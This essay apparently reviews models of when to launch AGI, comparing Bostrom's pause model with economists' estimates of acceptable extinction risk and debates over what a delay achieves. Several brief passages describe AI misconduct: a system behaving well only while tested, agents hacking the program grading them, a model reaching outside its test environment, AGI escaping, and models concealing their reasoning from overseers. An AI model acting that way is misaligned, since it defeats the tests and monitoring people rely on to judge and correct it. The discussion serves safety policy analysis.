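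### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom thinks safety would improve in a burst once AGI exists, rather than at the steady rate assumed so far. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. After that, they can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. They would make the easiest discoveries first, and progress would then slow.

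In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. The probability of catastrophe then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for just under four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If it starts at 50 percent, it is about 35 percent after four months and 26 percent after 1.3 years. The best time to launch is after 1.3 years, because a 5 percent yearly fall in risk isn't worth waiting for. If the risk then fell by 10 percent a year instead, the best time to launch would be after 4.1 years, when the risk would be about 19 percent.

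In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

To see why he wants to hurry at the start, suppose the risk is 50 percent today, AGI is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year until then. If nobody changes the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists and launch 6.3 years from now, at a risk of about 15 percent. If people could have AGI today instead, the best plan would be to pause for about four years and launch at a risk of 19 or 20 percent. The reason to hurry in this case is to launch more than two years sooner, even though the risk is a few points higher.

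This part of the paper relies on guesses about how safety research will go, and three seem especially doubtful. The first is that the burst of progress once the system exists will be the same size however little researchers have done beforehand. People who had spent five years developing tests and tools would probably learn more from the finished system than people starting from nothing. The second is that AGI is harmless until somebody launches it. But a company that had built such a system would want to use it internally, and it could escape or be stolen. The third, and most important, is that somebody will be able to pause when deploying the system would be most profitable. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

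Häggström counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That label is fair for the years before AGI, when Bostrom would often speed up development, but less fair for the period afterwards, when he wants a pause that companies racing each other might well skip.

### What safety tests would add

In the models so far, people know exactly how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers a case where they don't know but can run tests. When AGI arrives, the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe.

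In the scenario with the fast burst of progress, the first test would come after about ten weeks, when the average risk would be 40 percent. On Bostrom's assumptions, a pass would lower the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure would raise it to about 64 percent. A single test would therefore provide useful information but leave most of the uncertainty about the risk unresolved.

With tests, the best launch date depends on the results: earlier if the system keeps passing, later if it keeps failing. In one scenario the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off in both cases because they wait only when waiting is useful.

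Bostrom points out that tests only help if the people in charge act on the results. The tests also have to measure the right thing. A system that recognized it was being tested and behaved well until its release would pass however dangerous it was, and people following this policy would then launch it sooner because of the test.

### What if medicine improves without superintelligence?

If fewer people died while waiting, a delay would do less harm. Bostrom models an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1/1400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. In the first scenario above, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the starting risk is 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80 percent. These figures use a discount rate of 3 percent; at 1.5 percent, the pauses would be about 15 and 34 years.

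People could accept a longer wait for AGI even before the cures exist, if they expected them soon. Suppose they became confident that medicine would cut aging by 90 percent within five years. About as many of them would then die during a 50-year wait as would die now during a wait of less than ten years, so they could use the extra time to make AGI very safe.

Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would be more likely to rise than fall. New medicines need long trials, while AI just short of AGI could quickly help people make biological weapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled to 5 percent a year, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 percent would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

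One reader objected that Bostrom calculates what better medicine would change without estimating how likely it is. He models safety progress with four stages and eight scenarios, but gives no probability that researchers will learn to slow aging without superintelligence in the next 20 to 40 years. His main results therefore assume that they won't. Another reader defended him by citing the calculations above, but they only show what would follow if death rates fell.

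Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. But he noted that progress has been slow so far, that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, and that something else could wreck civilization in the meantime. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which is another reason to have any pause as late as possible. He admitted he had no numbers to offer.

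The objection is a good one, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that without superintelligence, some of the people alive today would reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years and the rest would have 40 years. If the first group were 10 percent of the population, the average would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97 to 87 percent. If the first group were half the population, that limit would fall to 49 percent.

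People who are confident that superintelligence would stop aging must think that the problem is solvable. They should then give human researchers some chance of solving it within the next 40 years, especially with the help of today's AI, though nobody knows how large that chance is.

### Too many people die in the model

Bostrom's model of deaths before the launch also overstates how many people would die in the first year. It assumes a constant hazard of 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people die every year. With 8.3 billion people, that would be more than 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real figure is about 63 million, or 0.76 percent.

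Both numbers can be right about the same population, because the risk of dying rises with age. The average person may well have 40 years left, and most of the deaths will come decades from now. Bostrom assumes a constant risk of dying, which gives the right average but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, when a pause would take place. This affects his waiting times but not his launch-or-never limit of 97 percent, which depends only on the average.

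These results come from putting other death rates into Bostrom's formula and do not appear in his paper. With an annual death rate of 0.76 percent, and risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should launch AI once the risk is about 6 percent, instead of 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, they should wait 20 years instead of 9.4.

That goes too far the other way, because the hazard won't stay at 0.76 percent. The people alive today get older each year, and newborns don't join the group. A more realistic version starts at 0.76 percent and lets the hazard grow by 3.7 percent a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. About 9 percent of people would then die in the first ten years, compared with 22 percent in Bostrom's version. The rule for when to launch stays the same, except that m₀ is now the hazard at the time of launch.

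| Starting risk and yearly fall | Constant 2.5% (Bostrom) | Constant 0.76% | Rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 11.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 14.9 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 24.7 years | 7.5 years |

The correction is largest where Bostrom's formula gives a short wait or none. With a starting risk of 20 percent, it lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eight years. The correction makes less difference when safety improves quickly, because the wait is then short at any death rate.

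The correction also makes less difference in Bostrom's more complicated models. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a life twice as good after the launch, it lengthens the wait in the main example from 6.7 to about 10 years. Much of the reason to hurry here is that people want the better life soon, which doesn't depend on how many of them die first. So the correction weakens Bostrom's case for short delays but doesn't overturn his broader point that people who care only about those alive today shouldn't want to wait until the risk is almost zero.

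These are averages, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than everyone else.

### How much would people lose by waiting longer?

The exact launch date matters less than it seems, because launching somewhat later than the best date reduces life expectancy only slightly. In Bostrom's original example, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, which gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years. Waiting another five years would reduce that by 3 percent, while lowering the risk of extinction from 18.6 percent to 11 percent. Launching too early reduces life expectancy more, by 23 percent if they launch immediately.

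One reader of the paper asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and they would launch at a risk of 6.3 percent, about a third of the risk they would accept if they cared only about themselves.

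## How much extinction risk would economists' models accept for longer lives?

Bostrom's timing model measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. Economists usually start from consumption, the goods and services people use, and ask how much danger a richer future would be worth. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University, did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. He found that wealth alone would usually justify only a small risk of extinction, but that longer lives could justify a large one.

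In his first model, society's only decision is how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone in any year it runs. When society switches it off, the growth and the risk both stop, and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

Jones needs a common measure for money and lives. He takes a standard American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. He calls this ratio v, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Society should switch the AI off when

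v = g / δ

where g is the yearly growth from AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, or γ. In Jones's model, γ describes how fast extra consumption loses value, whereas in Bostrom's it described how fast extra years of life lose value. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent.

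| γ | Time the AI runs | Consumption at the end, compared with now | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off immediately, whatever their γ. The same is true for any yearly risk above about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so we can't use the table to decide whether to build AI. But it shows that doubling a small risk can reduce the time people should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

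### Why extra wealth is worth so little

When γ is 2, the value of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. The value can't exceed 7 however high consumption rises, so wealth can make life at most one sixth better, while extinction would eliminate all of life's value. When γ is 3, wealth can add at most one twelfth.

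When γ is 1, there is no such ceiling. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.7, so people have a reason to keep taking risks as they get richer. If AI could make everyone infinitely rich at once, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers values of γ above 1.

The ceiling might rise, however. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited money could not have bought as good a life a thousand years ago as it could today, because so many useful things did not exist. New inventions could therefore keep raising the best life that money can buy. Many of the most important inventions are medical, and Jones deals with those separately.

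### What changes if AI also halves mortality

Jones's second model compares adopting AI permanently with never adopting it. The danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g₁, m₁)

Here g is growth and m is the mortality hazard, with 0 marking the world without AI and 1 the world with it. U is the total value of the future in each world. For γ above 1, and leaving out the size of today's population, which cancels,

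U(g, m) = ū / (ρ − b + m) + [c₀^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

Here ū is the ceiling on the value of a year, c₀ is consumption today, ρ is the discount rate and b is the birth rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent. Without AI, growth (g) is 2 percent and 1 percent of people die each year (m), so life expectancy is 100 years. If γ is 2, the formula becomes 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g), and the future without AI is worth 325.

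If AI raises growth to 10 percent and does nothing for health, the future is worth about 342, so people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If it also halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average, the future is worth 458 and the limit rises to 29 percent. Jones gives these limits:

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth at once, same mortality | Infinite wealth at once, mortality halved |
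|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, living twice as long is worth far more than becoming infinitely rich. Jones explains this by saying that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra income adds less and less utility as people get richer, but a lower death rate directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. In the first model, each person cares only about the sum of the yearly risks of extinction and ordinary death. An AI that added half a percentage point of extinction risk and removed half a point of ordinary mortality would leave everyone's chance of dying that year unchanged.

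The figure of about 25 percent comes almost entirely from mortality and discounting. If 1 percent of people die each year and the future is discounted by another 1 percent a year, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Fifty is a quarter less than 67, so a one-in-four chance of losing everything cancels the gain.

Suppose the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Without discounting, the gamble breaks even at a 50 percent chance of extinction, because the total amount of life doubles if humanity survives. Discounting lowers this limit because the extra years come at the end of each life.

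The limit also depends on how much longer people would live. The next table shows the limit at other mortality rates, using Jones's formula with γ at 2 and growth at 10 percent.

| Effect of AI on mortality | Life expectancy | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 4.9% |
| Cut by a tenth | 111 years | 9.7% |
| Cut by a quarter | 133 years | 17.0% |
| Halved | 200 years | 29.0% |
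| Cut to Bostrom's figure for people who don't age | 1,400 years | 49.6% |

Even curing aging justifies an extinction risk of only about 50 percent here, because at a discount rate of 1 percent the later centuries of life add little value. An AI that cured only a few diseases would justify much less than the 25 percent that people usually quote from Jones.

Slow clinical trials make less difference. If mortality halved ten years after society adopted AI, instead of immediately, the highest acceptable extinction risk would drop from 29 percent to about 26 percent.

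### Does "cautious" mean cautious about dying?

Jones finds that even cautious people would accept a one-in-four risk of extinction, but the γ of 3 that makes them cautious about gambling with their income doesn't make them cautious about gambling with their years. In his model, each extra year loses value only through discounting. If extra years also lost value at the rate Bostrom uses, the basic limit would fall from 25 percent to about 19. People who strongly prefer a certain 40 years to a risky 80 would set it lower still.

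Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. But he notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify accepting less risk. On the impersonal view, they are very different.

Jones's treatment of later generations is harder to interpret because his formula contains only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. It could describe a planner who cares only about people already alive and discounts at 1 percent, or one who also counts newborns and uses a discount rate one percentage point above the birth rate. Jones then lowers the difference to −0.45 percent to give the future more weight. With infinite wealth and a γ of 2, this reduces the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for mortality, but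 raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality.

This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that people who care about the far future should put safety first. The conflict arises because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. When fewer people die, the population then grows faster forever, so AI's medical benefits include an enormous number of extra people. His simpler example without discounting avoids endless growth but still doubles the population. If land, energy or stars limited how many people could live at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and medicine would hardly change the total amount of life. The 91 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much extinction risk someone with Bostrom's 2003 view should accept.

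In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tested how much the treatment of population changes the acceptable extinction risk. If AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and every extra person counted fully, society should accept a risk of up to 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version. The limit was 8 percent with a utility function in which the value of additional people falls quickly as population grows.

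### What if medicine improves anyway, or society waits?

Like Bostrom's launch-or-never model, Jones's second model leaves out other ways to get the benefits. It assumes mortality without AI would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary research would cut that rate by a quarter, the highest acceptable extinction risk would fall from 29 to about 18.5 percent.

Society could also adopt the same AI later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and only then apply a calculation like his. His formula can be used to work out how much the risk must fall to make waiting worthwhile, though he doesn't do this himself. Suppose γ is 2, AI would halve mortality, and the risk today is 10 percent. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5 percent. If the risk today is 25 percent, a fall of less than 0.2 percentage points is enough, because adopting the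 AI is only slightly better than never having it, so people lose little by waiting.

So a society that would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction rather than never have AI could still reasonably choose a pause, as could one that would accept Bostrom's limit of 97 percent.

### Why a similar model gives a limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a very different result from a similar calculation. They consider "transformative AI", meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. In their main example, this AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and discussion support 0.28.) With a γ of 1 the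 limit is 45 percent, and with a γ of 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

Discounting doesn't explain the gap. With a γ of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, their limit stays between 0.08 and 0.28 percent at every discount rate they try, from 0.2 to 5 percent. Steady population growth doesn't explain it either, because it has the same effect in their model as a lower discount rate. Their faster economic growth should make people accept more risk than Jones allows, not less.

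The biggest difference is the value of a year of life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year is worth six years' consumption, in line with American estimates. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at bare subsistence and measure today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, roughly what one would get by entering a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars and treating one dollar as enough to live on for a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for the average American in Jones's paper. If γ is 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption. People who value life that highly would hardly risk it for any amount of money.

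The other difference is that their AI makes people richer but doesn't make them live longer. The table separates the effects of the two differences, using their main example. Only the 0.28 percent figure is theirs. The rest come from changing the value of life, or from lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent to represent a fall in yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent.

| Value of a year of life | AI doesn't lengthen life | AI halves mortality |
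|---|---|---|
| 430 years' consumption | 0.28% | 17% |
| 6 years' consumption | 16% | 30% |

Either change alone closes most of the gap. Jones's value of life is the more believable of the two, because it reflects what people and governments pay to avoid danger. But those payments concern small risks, and nobody knows whether they are a good guide to a one-in-four chance of death. The result for longer life depends less on the value of life than the result for wealth does. Making a year of life about 70 times as valuable cuts the acceptable extinction risk from 16 to 0.28 percent if AI only makes people richer, but only from 30 to 17 percent if it also halves mortality.

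Growiec and Prettner discuss the possibility that AI could save lives, but they compare it to lowering the risk of human extinction from other causes, which they consider too small to matter much. Ordinary medicine has much more to offer, because about 1 percent of people die each year in Jones's model, whereas natural disasters might take hundreds of thousands of years to cause extinction. Their earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), uses the ordinary risk of death as a reason to discount the future. By that reasoning, a medical breakthrough should lower the discount rate, as in the last column.

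They have a better reason for treating extinction separately. A population can replace members who die only if others survive. Natural selection may therefore favor more caution about dangers that threaten the whole group at once than about equal dangers that strike people separately. This fits the intuition Jones mentions, though what evolution favors doesn't determine what people ought to do.

### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

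In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when society switches the AI off. This overstates the benefit of AI, since people would keep getting richer without it. Houlden adds 2 percent growth in the years without AI. With a γ of almost 1, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, this change reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31 percent to about 14 percent. On similar assumptions, people with a γ of 2 should never switch it on.

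Houlden also considers a six-month pause on an AI that would produce 30 percent growth. The pause would lower the AI's yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. In those cases it raised the value of the future by up to 3.27 percent, and in the others it lowered that value by up to about 0.4 percent.

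In this model, cautious people gain less from a safety pause because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, and making each of those years slightly safer doesn't help them much. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but in 2025 he reported a coding error in those results. The corrected code favors pausing in some additional cases.

These calculations cover growth but not medicine, so they would make a pause look better than it is if AI brought rapid medical breakthroughs. Houlden himself warns against taking the numbers literally.

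### Paying for safety

Besides delaying AI, society can spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI and asks how much it should spend on this. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly economic output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during Covid, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

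In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If it also counted one future generation as large as today's population, it should spend 29.5 percent.

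Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Estimates of how much spending reduces risk are mostly guesswork. Gan builds the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) around the fact that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

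Spending on AI safety can lower the risk without postponing any cures, as long as it doesn't take scientists away from medicine. But money can't replace time entirely, because some safety work may depend on earlier results or on AI models that don't exist yet.

### One planner making everyone's choice

All these economists imagine a single planner who weighs everyone's interests and can start or stop AI at will, which makes it possible to see which assumptions matter. In the models, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on longer lives than on wealth, unless γ is close to 1. The models can't show how dangerous AI is or whether it will halve mortality, because the economists assume those numbers. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones says that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

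Even a planner who wanted to respect everyone's preferences couldn't, because people would choose different levels of risk and extinction would kill them all. Jones's value for a year of life, six years' consumption, is an American average. With a γ of 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption. If AI raised growth to 10 percent at a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should switch it off immediately, but the poorer person should run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

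In practice, companies and governments make the decision, and they may not want what the planner would. Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also told Gilson (2026) that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may think that the others will race whatever it does, and that it might as well race too if it is safer than they are. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

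## How much safety does a year of delay buy?

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on the speed of safety progress, which Bostrom and the economists assume in their models. Counting only living people, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points, assuming AI would prevent all deaths, or by 0.15 points on more modest assumptions about medicine. Someone who thinks a year of delay removes five points of risk should therefore favor it on either assumption, but someone who thinks it removes only 0.05 points should reject it unless they also count future generations.

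Nobody has measured how much risk a year of delay removes, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since no AI has caused such a catastrophe. People have instead guessed how much safer a year would make AI, or said how much safer it would have to make AI for them to accept the deaths that come with the delay.

### Estimates and exchange rates

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one point. Both answers are consistent with the threshold of 0.76 points per year of delay, since the first trade offers 13 times that reduction per year and the second about an eighth of it. But they leave open the hundredfold range between 0.1 and 10 points per year, where most serious estimates fall. Barnett opposes a pause mainly because he thinks it would hardly lower the risk at all.

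An AI safety researcher who argued with him online in 2025 thought that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less could cut the risk by about half, because people would do much more safety work before the dangerous systems arrived. The researcher would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by only 0.1 points, or by 0.002 points if nothing else could go wrong in the meantime. These thresholds are far below 0.76 because the researcher gives future generations a lot of weight.

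They also argued about how much risk most people would accept. Another participant thought no government would knowingly take a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that societies would accept at most about 0.01 percent. Barnett put the common-sense figure closer to 1 percent, because people spend so much on healthcare and so little on preventing extinction. That spending is weak evidence, since a person can't buy a safer AI industry the way they can buy their own medical treatment.

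If a five-year pause would halve the risk, its benefit depends on how large the risk is to begin with. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk this century at 10 percent, the estimate McAleese uses, and Barnett used 2 percent to calculate deaths from a pause. The table shows what a five-year pause would achieve if it halved each of these risks, or a smaller one.

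| Risk without a pause | Points removed per year of pause | Above 0.76? | Above 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | No | No |

Two people can agree that five years of work would halve the risk and still disagree about the pause, because one thinks AI is much more dangerous to begin with. The pause is worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 7.6 percent on the stricter threshold, or about 1.5 percent on the looser one.

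McAleese is less hopeful about the speed of research. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to remove nearly all of that risk, which is a reduction of about one percentage point a year. He says his estimate only has to be right to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for his comparison of AI with asteroids, but not for deciding whether a delay is worth the deaths it would cause. One point a year is just above the 0.76-point threshold, while a tenth of a point is below even the looser threshold.

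Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but he gives no number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the right choices can make them "very small". Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, and replies that nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

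Both could be right about the first two years. Suppose the risk starts at 40 percent and halves every two years. Two years of delay would remove 20 points, but getting below 1 percent would take more than ten years. Someone who counted only living people and expected AI to prevent all deaths should stop waiting after about eight years, because the risk would be below 3 percent and another year would remove less than 0.76 points.

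### Slowdowns that cause only a short delay

Some measures that sound like long pauses would delay AI very little. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, and they assume the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

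Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

A four-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.25 percentage points, and a delay of two or three days needs to lower it by only about 0.005 points. The deaths caused by a mild slowdown are therefore a weak objection to it, but it also adds little time for safety work.

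### What people could do with the time

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that matter for building advanced AI safely: making progress on safety, judging how dangerous a system is, and holding back when going on would be too dangerous. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper.) Holding back helps mainly by giving people more time for safety research and for judging the danger, so if nobody did either during a pause, the delay would lead to deaths and add almost no safety.

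McAleese guesses that safety research will progress at a steady rate, because the effects that slow it and the effects that speed it up roughly cancel out. He expects researchers to make the easiest discoveries first, which slows later progress. But the field is growing, and as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

Amodei thinks having the right systems to study matters most. He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers. If he is right, a year of delay adds more safety now than it would have in 2023, and may add still more when models are closer to superintelligence. Bostrom similarly describes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists.

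By the same reasoning, a long pause would likely become less useful over time. If companies trained no stronger models, researchers would keep studying the same ones, and after some years they would probably have learned most of what they could from those models. Problems that appear only in stronger systems would still be unsolved when the pause ended.

A pause could also increase the number of people working on safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that a leading company stop its research on making models more capable and move those staff to alignment and to products. Suppose a company had nine capability researchers for every safety researcher. Moving a third of the capability researchers to safety would quadruple its safety staff. The transferred researchers would be less productive at first, but a year of this could still produce much more safety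 research than an ordinary year. A government ban that led companies to fire the same people would not have this advantage.

Institutions need time too. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and he thinks the public needs more time to decide how AI should be used. Two extra months might help a company finish testing a model it had already built, but they would hardly help a legislature that takes years to pass a law and set up an agency.

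### Do technologies become safe through use?

Barnett doubts that waiting makes technology safer. He argues that planes, cars, elevators, electrical systems and anesthesia became safe because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Thinking about them for longer, or testing them only in laboratories, would not have revealed most of the problems. He believes that AI works the same way, so halting its development would mostly interrupt the process that makes it safer.

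Barnett is right about much of the history, but regulators have often combined use with waiting. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. The crashes had exposed a problem with its flight-control software, and the pause gave Boeing time to fix it before more people died. A pause on AI could work in the same way, because people could keep using and learning from existing models while companies stopped training stronger ones. Barnett's argument is much stronger against a ban on using AI than against a delay to the next generation of models. One of his readers also pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly.

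Barnett also says he can find no historical case in which caution about something with potentially enormous consequences clearly proved right. Caution did help in a smaller case. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA declined to approve the sedative thalidomide because a reviewer kept asking for more safety data. Doctors in other countries prescribed it to pregnant women, and at least 10,000 babies were born with serious defects. The FDA's delay prevented thousands more. But the delay helped partly because the drug's use elsewhere revealed the harm, so the case supports both the value of waiting and Barnett's view of how people learn.

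People can learn from failures as they use a technology, but only while those failures are small enough to recover from. No plane crash could kill everyone, so engineers were able to learn from hundreds of them. Many AI failures are also recoverable. In the cyberattacks that Amodei cites as a reason for slowing down, the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and other companies could learn from what had happened. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, and that the damage would grow as AI became more powerful.

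It also teaches them little about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to have to. Barnett sees no evidence that current models are pretending in this way, and thinks the mere possibility is a poor basis for policy. His answer depends on the good behavior of current models being a guide to the behavior of much stronger ones, which his opponents doubt.

### Has AI become safer so far?

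Barnett points out that language models have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines without any pause in development. More recent evidence is mixed.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside a deliberately weakened test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. But the new model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee. They solved more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and could better control what their written reasoning revealed.

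Companies therefore seem able to reduce a bad behavior once they have found it, even while making their models more capable, but bad behaviors are getting harder to find.

None of this measures what a year of delay would achieve, because companies kept making their models more capable during that time. Safety might improve more in a year when capabilities stood still. If models are getting harder to monitor because they are getting more capable, a pause would stop that trend while researchers kept improving their methods. But the improvement in Mythos 5.2 happened without a pause, which fits Barnett's view that companies can fix many problems as they go.

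### Dangers that continue during a delay

A delay can also raise the total risk, because other things might destroy humanity in the meantime. McAleese separates state risks, which build up as long as humanity stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular event such as the launch of superintelligence.

He uses Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Together with a few similar dangers, these add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, about 1/300 of the one-point yearly reduction he expects from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much risk.

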